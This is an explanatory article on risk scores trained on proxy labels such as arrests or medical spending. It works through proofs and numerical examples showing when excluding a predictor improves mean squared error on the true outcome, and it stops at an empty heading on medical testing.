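# When excluding predictors from a model trained on a proxy label guarantees better predictions of the true outcome

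## Why is more information usually thought to help?

A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely or how severe a future event is for a particular person. Doctors use risk scores to choose treatments, banks to decide on loans, colleges to assess applicants, and judges to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Statistical models increasingly produce these scores. A developer collects past cases, each with some facts known at the time (the predictors) and a record of what happened afterwards (the label), and fits a rule that predicts the label from the predictors.

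The label often differs from the outcome that the model's user cares about. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the person again. A health system looking for the patients with the greatest medical need trains its model on what patients cost, because it has records only of spending. An employer looking for merit has managers' ratings of earlier employees instead. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern in medicine, employment and criminal justice.

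The true outcome, Y, is what the model is meant to predict, such as offending or medical need. The proxy label, Y′, is the recorded outcome that the developer trains the model on instead. The label error, S, is the difference Y′ − Y. Label bias is label error that varies systematically with people's characteristics, for example if police arrest people for the same conduct more often in some places than in others.

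A proxy label is the target a model is trained to predict, but "proxy" is also commonly used for an input that stands in for a legally protected trait such as race or gender. A model can have either one without the other. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) describes much of the debate about risk assessment as being about proxies of the second kind. Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania who designed several algorithms for Philadelphia's criminal justice system, used the word this way when he told the New York Times that they use no ZIP codes or other location data that could be a proxy for race (the article appears in the Yale Class of 1964's *Dick Berk ’64 in NY Times article on algorithms in criminal justice*).

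### The best prediction, and why an extra predictor cannot hurt it

Comparing predictions requires a measure of error. The usual choice is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each person's outcome and the prediction. Squaring makes all errors positive and gives large errors much more weight than small ones.

In an invented example with eight patients, the true outcome is the number of chronic conditions each patient will have next year. Age is a retained predictor, X, which always stays in the model. Insurance type is the candidate predictor, Z, which the developer may keep or drop.

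| Age (X) | Insurance (Z) | Conditions of the two patients (Y) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Basic | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Under 60 | Generous | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| 60 or over | Basic | 4 and 6 | 5 |
| 60 or over | Generous | 3 and 5 | 4 |

The conditional expectation of Y given X, written E[Y | X], is the average of Y among people who have the same X. It is 1.5 for the four younger patients and 4.5 for the four older ones. The conditional expectation given both predictors, E[Y | X, Z], is the average in the last column. Predicting the overall average of 3 for every patient gives a mean squared error of 3.5. Using age lowers the error to 1.25, and using both age and insurance lowers it to 1.

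That the last step lowered the error is no accident of these numbers. Write m for E[Y | X, Z], and let g be any other prediction rule based on X and Z. Since Y − g = (Y − m) + (m − g), squaring and averaging gives

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²] + 2E[(Y − m)(m − g)].

The last term is zero. Among people with the same X and Z, m − g is a fixed number, and Y − m averages to zero because m is that group's own average. Now let g be E[Y | X], the best prediction from X alone. This is a legitimate choice, because a rule that ignores Z is still one of the rules available to somebody who knows Z. What remains is

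error using X alone = error using X and Z + E[(E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | X])²].

The final term is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. In the table it is 0.25, the difference between 1.25 and 1. If Z added no information about Y beyond that in X, the two conditional expectations would be equal and the term would be zero. Adding a predictor therefore lowers the error if the predictor is useful and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

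This argument assumes that the developer knows the averages exactly, in the same population where the score will be used. Real models meet neither condition, which gives two familiar reasons to drop predictors, both unrelated to proxy labels. First, when the sample is small, each added predictor means more to estimate from the same data. Berk (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, describes the resulting trade-off, in which a more complex fit has less bias but its forecasts vary more from one sample to the next. Second, the population may change after training, so that a predictor's old relation to the outcome no longer holds. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in a critique of decision-making based on such forecasts, list this problem separately from the mismatch between a label and the outcome one cares about. More data eases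 the first problem, and data from the right population eases the second. Neither removes label bias, because additional arrest records still measure arrests rather than crime.

Dropping a suspect variable can make predictions worse, even when data are scarce. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) studied models with fewer training examples than features and with error-free labels. They removed a "spurious" feature, one that adds no information to the other features. In their smallest example, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it gives no information about z₂'s effect on the target. Of the many rules that fit this example perfectly, the learning procedure picks the one with the smallest weights. Without s, that rule gives z₂ a weight of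 zero. With s, it divides the weight between z₁ and s, which gives z₂ an implicit weight of α. The correct weight is 2, so removing s increases the error in z₂'s weight whenever α is between 0 and 4.

### The kitchen-sink position

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use "kitchen sink" to describe the view that developers should give an algorithm all available data. On this view, informative data will improve the forecasts, and the algorithm will discard the rest without making them worse. Nyarko puts it more casually in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024): "It can't hurt, right?" The paper attributes the view to Berk's 2019 book *Machine Learning Risk Assessments in Criminal Justice Settings* and to two articles on medicine by the economist Charles Manski, one of them with John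 Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani.

The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs summarizes the aim of Berk's book as applying machine learning to very large datasets with an emphasis on forecasting accuracy. Berk has put it more colorfully. He would use sun spots or shoe size if he could, he said in an interview that Simply Statistics' *Statistical Crime Fighter* (2012) excerpts, because an algorithm with enough predictors "finds things that you wouldn't anticipate." He had some evidence for this. Philadelphia's parole officers were surprised to learn that the crime for which an offender was sentenced, whether murder or simple drug possession, did not predict later violent crime, while the age at first offense predicted it far better. An analyst who had chosen the predictors by professional intuition might well have kept the wrong one. (Berk's practice was more restrained than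 the remark, as the missing ZIP codes show.)

This rests on Berk's distinction between models and algorithms. He uses "model" to mean an explicit theory of how the world works, which can be wrong. An algorithm is a way of computing something, and he argues that it makes no sense to call one misspecified because it contains no theory.

In medicine, the argument is about decisions. *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (Manski 2021, published in *Health Economics* in 2022) starts from what Manski describes as a long-standing consensus that clinicians should assess risk using all easily observed patient characteristics that have predictive power. The article responds to a dispute over race in medical scores, but the argument is general. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani 2022, final version 2023) proves it for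 a clinician choosing between treatments A and B. A clinician who knows only x must choose one treatment for everyone with that x. A clinician who also knows z can choose separately for each subgroup, or still give everyone the same treatment, so the average benefit cannot fall. It rises if knowing z changes the best treatment for anybody. The gain is the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by their average benefit from the change.

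On this account, a predictor need not cause what it predicts. Manski's example is the National Cancer Institute's breast cancer tool, which takes into account whether a woman's mother, sisters or daughters have had the disease. Relatives share genes and often surroundings, and one can use family history without knowing how much each contributes. Manski holds that the same is true of any other characteristic. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) restates the point that a variable can be an informative predictor whether or not a causal link has been established.

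The predictor also doesn't need to be accurate. Manski and colleagues quote the developers of a fracture-risk tool, who accept that people are known to underreport their drinking, as long as the understated figure consistently indicates risk. The developers are right, because the proof above makes no assumptions about what Z measures or how well, though it does require Y to be the true outcome.

### Where the proof fails with a proxy label

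Manski and colleagues state that requirement explicitly, assuming that their outcome accurately measures the state of health on which a patient's welfare depends and adding that it "is not a proxy." Their theorem holds under that assumption, and the later work on label bias does not refute it. But it is unclear how many risk scores in use meet the assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues think that virtually none do. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, though arrest and spending are well-known examples of proxy labels.

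Suppose the health system in the invented example has no data on conditions and trains on spending, and that each condition costs $1,000 a year to treat, which keeps the units comparable. Patients with basic insurance go without $1,000 of care, and patients with generous insurance receive $1,000 more care than their conditions require. The reduced model is the best prediction of the proxy label from X alone, E[Y′ | X], and the full model is the best prediction from both X and Z, E[Y′ | X, Z].

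| Age (X) | Insurance (Z) | Conditions (Y) | Spending in thousands (Y′) | Reduced model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Basic | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Under 60 | Generous | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 60 or over | Basic | 4 and 6 | 3 and 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 60 or over | Generous | 3 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 4.5 | 5 |

Adding insurance to the model lowers its mean squared error in predicting spending from 1.25 to 1, as the proof requires, but raises its error in predicting medical need from 1.25 to 2.

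The step that fails is the one that made the last term of the expansion disappear. Write h for the full model and g for the reduced one. The same algebra gives

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − h)²] + E[(h − g)²] + 2E[(Y − h)(h − g)].

Earlier, the difference between the outcome and the prediction averaged to zero within every group, because the prediction was the group's average of that outcome. Now h is the group's average of the proxy Y′ instead. Since Y′ = Y + S, the full model equals E[Y | X, Z] + E[S | X, Z], and Y − h averages to −E[S | X, Z] within each group, which in the table is +1 for patients with basic insurance and −1 for patients with generous insurance. The last term is then −1, and the sum is 1.25 = 2 + 0.25 − 1. When the last term is negative, the error on the left can be smaller than the full model's error on the right. The term vanishes again if the label error has the same average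 in every group, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use this to prove that extra predictors remain harmless under purely random error.

An ordinary test of the model would not reveal any of this. Such a test compares forecasts of spending with actual spending in records held back from training, and insurance predicts spending well. Automatic variable selection also judges variables by how well they predict the recorded label. The backward elimination that Berk describes removes the variable whose loss least worsens the fit to that label. So the assurance that an algorithm will discard unhelpful data holds only for data that don't help predict the proxy.

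Advocates of using more information know that labels can be flawed. Berk notes that a prior record can contain arrests motivated by racial animus, that a charge may not match the conduct behind it, and that such errors carry forward into the results. He says the algorithm itself is not at fault and looks for remedies elsewhere. Manski quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on the target variable rather than the inputs, because a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses. Obermeyer and colleagues call an algorithm biased if people with equal scores have unequal needs. By that standard the reduced model in the example is also biased, because among patients who score 1.5, those with basic insurance average two conditions and those with generous insurance average one. But its error on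 medical need is well below the full model's. Better labels would be a better remedy, but a developer who cannot get them still has to choose the inputs, and that choice affects how wrong the score will be.

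## When exactly does dropping a predictor help?

In the invented example, adding insurance type to the model raised its error on medical need by 0.75. Theorem 1 of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives a formula for this change that holds in any population where the true outcome and the proxy label have finite variance. X and Z may each be one variable or several, and they may be related to each other, the true outcome, and the proxy label in any way.

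The formula uses the covariance of two quantities A and B given X, written Cov(A, B | X). To compute it, we take the people who share one value of X, multiply each person's difference from the group's average A by their difference from the group's average B, and average these products. The covariance is positive if people in the group with a high A tend to have a high B, and negative if they tend to have a low B.

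### Theorem 1 and its proof

As before, h is the full model's prediction and g is the reduced model's. Let D = h − g, the adjustment that knowing Z makes to a person's prediction. In the example, D is −0.5 for patients with basic insurance and +0.5 for patients with generous insurance. Let Δ be the full model's mean squared error on the true outcome minus the reduced model's, so that a positive Δ means that adding Z makes the predictions worse. Then

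Δ = V − 2C, where V = E[D²] and C = E[Cov(h, Y | X)].

The proof starts from Y − h = (Y − g) − D. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

E[(Y − h)²] = E[(Y − g)²] + E[D²] − 2E[D(Y − g)],

and therefore Δ = V − 2E[D(Y − g)].

We still need to show that E[D(Y − g)] equals C. Among people with the same X, the full model's predictions average to the reduced model's prediction, because both are averages of the same proxy label, one over finer groups and one over the whole group. So D averages to zero in every such group. The reduced prediction g is constant within each group, so Dg also averages to zero, and E[D(Y − g)] reduces to E[DY]. Because D averages to zero within each group, the average of DY there is the covariance of D and Y. This is also the covariance of h and Y, since D and h differ only by the constant g. Averaging over all the groups gives C.

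V is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. If C is zero or negative, Δ is at least as large as V, so dropping Z does not increase the error. If the two models also give different predictions for some share of the population, V is positive and dropping Z lowers the error. In the insurance example, V is 0.25 and C is −0.25, so Δ = 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which matches the tables.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues write V differently, as E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)], the average variance of the proxy label among people with the same X minus its average variance among people with the same X and Z. The two forms are equal because a quantity's variance is its average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages, a standard result derived in The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Law of total variance*. Their form makes it easier to see that V is the amount by which adding Z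 lowers the squared error on the proxy label.

V is the gain a developer sees when testing the model on held-out records, but in the formula for the true outcome it adds to the error, and C has to offset it. If the proxy label were the true outcome, C would equal V and Δ would be −V, the usual improvement from an extra predictor. If Z has no relation to the true outcome among people with the same X, C is zero, and the error on the true outcome rises by as much as the error on the proxy falls.

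Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, restate the identity using three terms: how well the reduced model predicts the proxy, how well the full model predicts it, and how the true outcome correlates with the full model's predictions given the retained predictors. They call the correlation the operative term because the full model always predicts the proxy at least as well as the reduced model. This is fair when the correlation is zero or negative, and they argue that it is roughly zero in the graduate admissions data they study. When the correlation is positive, the size of V also matters, because the full model can still predict the true outcome worse than the reduced model if C is less than half of V.

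### The opposite-sign condition

C is awkward to judge directly, since it involves the full model's predictions. Corollary 1 of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues replaces it with two signs, at the price of two more assumptions. Z must be a single variable with finite variance, and the full model must have the form

h = f(X) + cZ,

where f can be any function of the retained predictors and the proxy slope c is the same number for everybody. Suppose that the two models differ. If the average covariance of Z with the true outcome given X is zero, or has the opposite sign to the average covariance of Z with the proxy label given X, then dropping Z strictly lowers the squared error on the true outcome.

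The proof takes two short steps. Among people with the same X, f(X) is a fixed number and doesn't affect any covariance, so

C = c · E[Cov(Z, Y | X)].

The same form of the full model gives Cov(Z, Y′ | X) = c · Var(Z | X). Since a variance cannot be negative, c has the same sign as the average covariance of Z with the proxy label. If the average covariance of Z with the true outcome has the opposite sign, C is the product of a positive and a negative number, so it is negative, and by Theorem 1 dropping Z improves predictions of the true outcome.

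In the insurance example, insurance is coded as 0 for basic and 1 for generous. Among patients of the same age, those with generous insurance on average spend $1,000 more and have one fewer condition. With spending in thousands of dollars, the proxy slope is +1 and the true slope is −1. The corollary applies because the signs are opposite, so a developer who knew only the signs could have known to drop insurance without calculating anything.

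Both signs are conditional on the retained predictors X. A variable can correlate positively with the true outcome in the whole population but negatively among people with the same values of X (a model of arrests and neighborhoods relies on this). Whether dropping Z helps therefore depends on which other predictors are retained, because changing them can change either slope.

The constant slope is the more restrictive assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that it holds if the proxy label and the predictors jointly follow a normal distribution, because the best prediction is then a straight-line function of each predictor. If Z is a yes/no predictor, a straight line in Z always fits because a line can pass through any two points. But the step from "no" to "yes" must still be the same size at every X, and many risk scores don't have this property. In logistic regression, a common method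 for yes/no labels such as rearrest, the same change in Z shifts the predicted probability more for people near 50 percent than for people near 0 or 100.

### The exact condition

Dropping Z helps whenever C is negative or zero, and it can also help when C is positive. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues do not state a necessary and sufficient condition, but one follows from their identity with a little algebra.

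Because Y′ = Y + S, the full model's adjustment D is the sum of two parts, T and R. T = E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | X] is the amount by which knowing Z changes the best prediction of the true outcome. R = E[S | X, Z] − E[S | X] is the amount by which knowing Z changes the best prediction of the label error.

C is E[DY], as the proof of Theorem 1 showed. Within a group that shares both X and Z, D is a fixed number, so Y can give way to its group average, E[Y | X] + T. The first part of that average drops out, because D averages to zero given X. This leaves C = E[DT], and completing the square gives

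Δ = E[D²] − 2E[DT] = E[(D − T)²] − E[T²] = E[R²] − E[T²].

E[T²] is the variance in the true outcome that Z explains beyond X, and E[R²] is the variance in the label error that Z explains beyond X. Dropping Z lowers the squared error on the true outcome if and only if E[R²] is larger than E[T²].

The same terms divide up each model's error. For the insurance example, the parts are:

| Part of the squared error on medical need | Reduced model | Full model |
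|---|---|---|
| Variation in need that neither age nor insurance predicts | 1 | 1 |
| Label error that age alone predicts | 0 | 0 |
| Information about need that the model lacks without insurance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Label error that the model picks up from insurance | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.25 | 2 |

The first two rows are always the same for both models, so the choice is between losing Z's information about the true outcome and learning Z's information about the label error. Dropping Z does nothing about label error associated with the retained predictors. If older patients had also gone without care, the second row would be positive whether or not the model used insurance. The condition determines only which of the two models is better, and both may be poor.

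A result in Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, gives a second way to derive the exact condition. They compare a linear regression trained on the proxy with one trained on the true outcome, both using the same predictors. Training on the proxy increases the squared error on the true outcome by at least the mean square of the linear prediction of the label error from those predictors. Lower bounds cannot be subtracted from each other, but this one is an equality for the best linear predictions in the whole population. Applying it to X alone and to X and Z together, then subtracting, gives the exact condition, with "explains" now meaning "explains linearly." Mikhaeil and colleagues themselves use the bound to show how label error degrades a regression's predictions. Their remedy is to model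 the label error, which they find can improve accuracy more than dropping a predictor does.

### Half the slope

The condition becomes a simple comparison when both outcomes change with Z at a constant rate. Suppose that among people with the same X, one more unit of Z goes with a rise of c in the proxy label, b in the true outcome and s in the label error, so that c = b + s. The adjustments are then cZ, bZ and sZ, each measured from the average Z of people with the same X. Writing v for the average variance of Z given X,

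Δ = (s² − b²)v = (c² − 2bc)v.

So dropping Z helps when the error slope is larger in size than the true slope, |s| > |b|. If b and c have opposite signs, this always holds, because the size of s is the distance between b and c, which is then larger than the size of either. If b and c have the same sign, it holds when b is less than half of c in size.

We can see geometrically why the dividing line is one half. The right slope on Z for predicting the true outcome is b. Dropping Z amounts to using a slope of 0, and keeping it means using a slope of c. The better choice is whichever slope is closer to b, and the midpoint between 0 and c is c/2.

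With the proxy slope fixed at 1, the change in squared error per unit of v is:

| True slope b | Error slope s | Change from adding Z | Better model | Do the signs of b and c settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.2 | +1.4 | Reduced | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | Reduced | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | Reduced | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Equal | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | Full | No |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | Full | No |
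| 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | Full | No |

At b = 0.3 the calculation is 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.4, and at b = 0.7 it is 0.3² − 0.7² = −0.4. The opposite-sign condition misses the third row, where Z predicts the true outcome and has the right sign, but adding it to a model trained on the proxy makes the predictions worse. A developer who checks only whether a variable is related to the true outcome would keep Z. In the last row, the proxy label understates Z's relation to the true outcome, so the label error depends on Z, but the full model still predicts better. Label bias related to a predictor is therefore not a sufficient reason to drop it.

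The exact condition is harder to use than the sign condition. Records of the proxy label can be used to estimate c, and therefore the threshold c/2, but not b. A rough idea of how the true outcome relates to Z is enough to judge that b is negative, but judging whether b is above or below c/2 requires a quantitative estimate of that relationship.

When Z is a list of variables, the exact condition applies to the list as a whole, so keeping the whole list can be better than dropping it even if some of its variables make predictions worse. Suppose two predictors are independent of each other and of X, and each has variance 1 and a proxy slope of 1. The first has a true slope of 0.3 and the second a true slope of 0.8. Adding both changes the squared error by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so keeping both is better than dropping both. Keeping only the second is better still, because it changes the squared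 error by −0.6.

### Slopes that differ between groups

In the paper's 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved Theorem 1 under a stricter condition and without the identity. They required the covariance between the full model's predictions and the true outcome to be zero or negative at every value of X. The 2024 version requires this only on average, so it covers every case the earlier theorem did, and more. The preprint also treated Z as a single variable.

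The two versions of Corollary 1 do not line up so neatly. The preprint lets the proxy slope vary with X, so that Z may matter more for some people than for others, but it requires Z's covariances with the proxy label and the true outcome to have opposite signs at every X. The published version compares only the average signs, and in return it requires a constant slope. Neither version implies the other. (The last line of the published proof still has no averages in it, just as in the preprint. The argument needs them there, and putting them back repairs it.)

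Combining the weaker requirement from each version, so that slopes may vary and signs need only be opposite on average, does not guarantee better predictions. Suppose X divides the population into two equally large strata, and Z has a variance of 1 in each.

| | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy slope c | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| True slope b | 3 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Error slope s | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
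| Change in squared error from adding Z, s² − b² | −9 | −7 | −8 |

On average, Z has a positive relation to the proxy label and a negative relation to the true outcome, yet adding Z lowers the squared error on the true outcome by 8. In the first stratum, Z has the same slope for the proxy as for the true outcome. In the second, the proxy slope has the right sign and a quarter of the right size, which still predicts better than ignoring Z. The averages have opposite signs only because the true slope is further below zero in the second stratum than the proxy slope is. The first step of the corollary's proof fails here because the proxy slope varies between strata. With a constant slope, C is c times an average covariance. With slopes of 3 and −1, C is the average of the products, (3 × 3 + (−1) × (−4)) / 2 = 6.5, which the separate averages don't determine.

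Even with the same people and labels, whether excluding Z helps also depends on the kind of model. The drop of 8 assumes a full model flexible enough to learn a separate slope in each stratum. An ordinary linear regression that includes the stratum and Z but no interaction between them would fit a single slope of 1, the average across the strata. Including Z would then raise its squared error on the true outcome by 1² − 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = 2, so Z should be excluded from this regression even though it improves the flexible model.

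The paper's abstract summarizes the corollary without mentioning the constant slope. It advises excluding a feature whose correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs given the other features. Mikhaeil and colleagues restate the rule as one about including a feature "in a regression," which is safe if they mean a regression with one slope for Z. For the decision trees and other flexible methods that many developers now use, the short rule is safe only if the signs are opposite in every group.

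Under the preprint's stricter condition, dropping Z also does no harm at any value of X, because the identity holds separately at each value and the signs are opposite everywhere. The published condition ensures only that predictions improve on average across the population. Suppose there are two equal strata, and Z again has a variance of 1 in each. The proxy slope is 1 in both, while the true slope is 0.8 in the first and −1 in the second. The average true slope is −0.1, so the published corollary applies, and dropping Z lowers the overall error by 1.2. But the error falls by 3 in the second stratum and rises by 0.6 in the first, which could matter if the strata are, say, two age groups or two hospitals.

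### What "guarantee" covers

Like the earlier proof that an extra predictor cannot hurt, the theorem assumes exact averages in the population where the score will be used. In a finite sample, chance can decide which fitted model does better when Δ is close to zero. Isley and colleagues make the same reservation about their related result, which describes a model fitted to unlimited data. In their admissions data, though, the gap in squared error predicted from the 2024 identity agreed with the gap they measured.

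More data do not help if the model has the wrong form. The proof requires the full model's adjustments to average to zero among people with the same X, and a misspecified model's adjustments may not. Linear regression is a partial exception. Even if the true relations are curved, the best-fitting line leaves Z's adjustment uncorrelated with every linear function of X, and the same algebra gives Δ = (s² − b²)v, where b and s are now regression coefficients and v is the variance of the part of Z that X does not linearly predict. This exception does not extend to methods that deliberately shrink coefficients. In the earlier case with c = 1 and b = 0.3, adding Z raised the error by 0.4. If a penalty halves the fitted slope to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, adding Z changes the error by 0.5² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.05, a slight improvement.

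The true outcome and the proxy label must also be on a common scale, because the label error is the difference between them. A difference between dollars and chronic conditions is meaningless without a conversion rate, and the exact condition depends on that rate. Halving every value of the proxy label has the same effect on Z's slope as the penalty just described, and it changes the same +0.4 to −0.05. The sign condition does not depend on the rate. Multiplying the proxy label by any positive number k changes Δ to k²V − 2kC, which stays positive for every k if C is zero or negative and the models differ. In the insurance example, C is −0.25, so adding insurance would not help at any conversion rate. Adding a constant to the proxy label affects neither condition, because it shifts both models' predictions equally and cancels out of D.

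All of these results concern mean squared error. A hospital that enrolls the hundred patients with the highest scores needs to rank patients correctly, and a lower squared error doesn't ensure a better ranking.

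## How does the kind of error in the proxy change the answer?

Under the exact condition, a developer should drop a predictor that explains more of the label error than of the true outcome. Developers usually can't see the label error in individual cases, but they often know something about its source, such as a clerk's typing mistakes or a test that misses some infections. Sometimes this is enough to decide whether to keep Z.

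### Random errors in an amount

The mildest kind of label error is noise unrelated to the predictors. Suppose the health system in the insurance example has no gaps in care, but its billing office makes random mistakes that raise or lower patients' recorded spending. If the mistakes have the same distribution for patients of every age and insurance type, the label error S is independent of X and Z. The full model then predicts the true outcome at least as well as the reduced model (Proposition 1 in the supplement to the paper by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues).

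The proof is short. Let μ be the average label error. Because S is independent of the predictors, it averages μ in every group, so the full model predicts E[Y | X, Z] + μ and the reduced model predicts E[Y | X] + μ. Each is the best prediction of the true outcome, shifted by the same constant. For the full model,

E[(E[Y | X, Z] + μ − Y)²] = E[(E[Y | X, Z] − Y)²] + μ²,

because E[Y | X, Z] − Y averages to zero and the cross term disappears. The reduced model's error also contains μ², which cancels when we subtract one error from the other. What remains is the comparison between the two best predictions of the true outcome, where an extra predictor cannot hurt.

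The proposition's assumptions are stronger than necessary. By the exact condition, including Z cannot worsen predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same X, the average label error is the same at every value of Z. The billing mistakes could be larger for patients with generous insurance, who have more bills, as long as they average out to the same amount. They could also depend on age, because both models would then make the same mistake.

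Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that social scientists may have paid less attention to errors in outcomes than to errors in predictors because they often assume that outcome errors are random. When that assumption is right, the kitchen-sink position, that a model should include every available predictor, is also right.

### Yes/no labels with constant error rates

Many proxy labels are yes/no records, such as whether police rearrested someone. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the label error is 0 or −1 for a person who reoffended and 0 or +1 for a person who didn't. The error therefore depends on the true outcome, and through it on anything that predicts the true outcome. Proposition 1 then doesn't apply, even if the mistakes occur at random.

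Suppose the records miss a share e₁ of the true yes cases and wrongly show a yes for a share e₀ of the true no cases, and that these shares are the same for everybody. If p is the probability of a true yes given X and Z, the probability of a recorded yes is

(1 − e₁)p + e₀(1 − p) = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives a more general version of this formula, in which error rates may differ from person to person. Subtracting p gives the average label error, e₀ − (e₀ + e₁)p, which falls as p rises. So if Z is related to the true outcome, it is also related to the label error.

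The relation is too weak to matter, though. In the notation of the exact condition, T is the amount by which knowing Z changes the best prediction of the true outcome, and R is the same for the label error. The constant e₀ drops out of R, which leaves R = −(e₀ + e₁)T and

Δ = E[R²] − E[T²] = −[1 − (e₀ + e₁)²] · E[T²].

If the two error rates add up to less than 1, Δ is negative or zero, and the model should keep Z. E[T²] is the improvement Z would bring if the labels were perfect, so the expression in square brackets is the share of that improvement that remains despite the errors. If the records miss 40% of reoffenses and wrongly show a reoffense for 5% of people who did not reoffend, the share is 1 − 0.45², or about 80%.

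Requiring the rates to add up to less than 1 is standard. Menon and colleagues point out that at exactly 1 the recorded label contains no information about the true one, and above 1 the two are negatively correlated, so every informative predictor makes the forecasts worse. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that one of the two rates can still be high. For example, arrest records that miss 70% of offenders meet the requirement if they wrongly implicate fewer than 30% of everyone else.

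Constant error rates still cause problems. The model's probabilities all lie between e₀ and 1 − e₁, so it understates the highest risks. It also needs more data. Diochnos presents a 1988 result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird for the case where both rates equal η. A classifier that is wrong about a share r of the true labels disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)r of the recorded ones. With η at 20%, classifiers that are wrong about 10% and 15% of the true labels disagree with 26% and 29% of the recorded labels. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, so a test against the recorded labels picks the right one, unlike in the insurance example. But the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so detecting it takes a larger sample. In the chapter's theorem, the sample size that guarantees a given accuracy is 25 times as large if η may be as high as 40% as it is without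 errors.

If the error rates vary only with the retained predictors X, they are still constant among people with the same X, so the calculation above holds within each of those groups. For example, if the chance of detection depends only on the area where a person lives, and the model already includes area, then unequal detection is no reason to leave out age.

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives rapid COVID tests as an example of labels with a fixed failure rate. It also lists diagnostic tasks in which errors are more common in some populations than in others. If Z is membership of such a population, the argument for keeping Z no longer holds.

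### Detection that differs between groups

Take two equally large areas and a model with no predictors other than the area, Z, which is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The police record 30% of offenders in the first area and 60% in the second, and they never record an offense that didn't happen. We can compare two assumptions about how many people really offend:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
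| True rate, first and second area | 20% and 30% | 20% and 22% |
| Recorded rate, first and second area | 6% and 18% | 6% and 13.2% |
| True slope b | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Proxy slope c | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| Error slope s | 0.02 | 0.052 |
| Better model | Full | Reduced |

In both cases the second area has more offenders and more recorded offenders, so the signs of b and c agree. In case A the recorded difference between the areas is only slightly larger than the true difference, and b is well above half of c. In case B most of the recorded difference comes from detection, and b is below half of c, which is 0.036.

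Comparing the predictions with the true offending rates gives the same answer. In case B, the full model predicts 6% and 13.2%, which are 14 and 8.8 percentage points too low. The reduced model predicts 9.6% for everyone, which is 10.4 and 12.4 points too low. The squares of these gaps average about 137 for the full model and 131 for the reduced one. In case A, they average 170 for the full model and 194 for the reduced one. Both models badly understate offending in both cases.

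How different must the true rates be for the area to be worth keeping? Write p₁ and p₂ for the true rates and d₁ and d₂ for the shares of offenders that the police record. Then b = p₂ − p₁ and c = d₂p₂ − d₁p₁. When c is positive, dropping the area helps if b is less than c/2, which rearranges to

p₂ / p₁ < (2 − d₁) / (2 − d₂).

With detection at 30% and 60%, the right side is 1.7/1.4, or about 1.21. If the first area's true rate is 20%, the second area's must be above about 24.3% for area to be worth keeping as a predictor. The model should also include area if the second area's true rate is below 10%, because its recorded rate is then below the first area's despite the closer policing, and the records correctly show it as the safer area. Between 10% and 24.3%, the model should exclude area. The opposite-sign condition covers only the part of this range up to 20%.

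These limits apply to unadjusted recorded rates. In case A, the police record 48% of all offenders. A developer who knew this and scaled up every rate to match the true total would get rates of 12.5% and 37.5%, and c would rise to 0.25. Half of c would then be more than b, so the area should be dropped in case A too.

There is evidence of unequal detection for some offenses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movement to measure speeding and found that ticketing differed between neighborhoods even after adjusting for speeding. According to *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), such differences can also come from access to ways of reporting a crime, trust in public institutions, and how officials classify incidents.

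### Unequal medical testing

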